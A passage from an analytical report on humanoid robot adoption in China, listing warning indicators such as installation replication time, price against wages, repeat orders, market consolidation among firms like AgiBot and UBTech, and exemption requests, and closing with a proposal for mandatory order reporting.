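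- The time it takes to copy an installation. AgiBot needed about four months to get its first factory workstation running, but only one to two weeks for each later one. If other companies manage this with different tasks, factories could fill up with robots quickly after a long period of trials.
- Price compared with wages. MERICS cites an estimate that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan, or two years of a Chinese worker's labour costs. The average industrial model costs 300,000 to 500,000. The founder of UBTech has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, which would put the break-even price closer to 80,000. But prices can fall fast, as Unitree's average did, from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025.
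- Repeat orders without subsidies. A company that buys a second batch with its own money has probably started to depend on the first.
- Fewer designs. China had more than 400 humanoid models by June, and Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) counts over 140 manufacturers, although it also reports that the industry is consolidating. Market shares still change quickly. AgiBot's fell from 43% in the first half of the year to 29% in the third quarter, while UBTech's rose from 4% to 20%. Stable shares and common parts would suggest that the main design choices were settling.
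- Requests for exemptions, like the American waivers for foreign-made robots. A growing number would show that owners can no longer easily replace their machines.

Exemption requests come after the time for setting rules has started to run out. Orders for reducers and production lines give earlier warning, but companies rarely publish them. A government that wants to use these orders as a warning would have to require manufacturers and their suppliers to report them, starting while there are still few enough companies and robots to keep the first reports simple.
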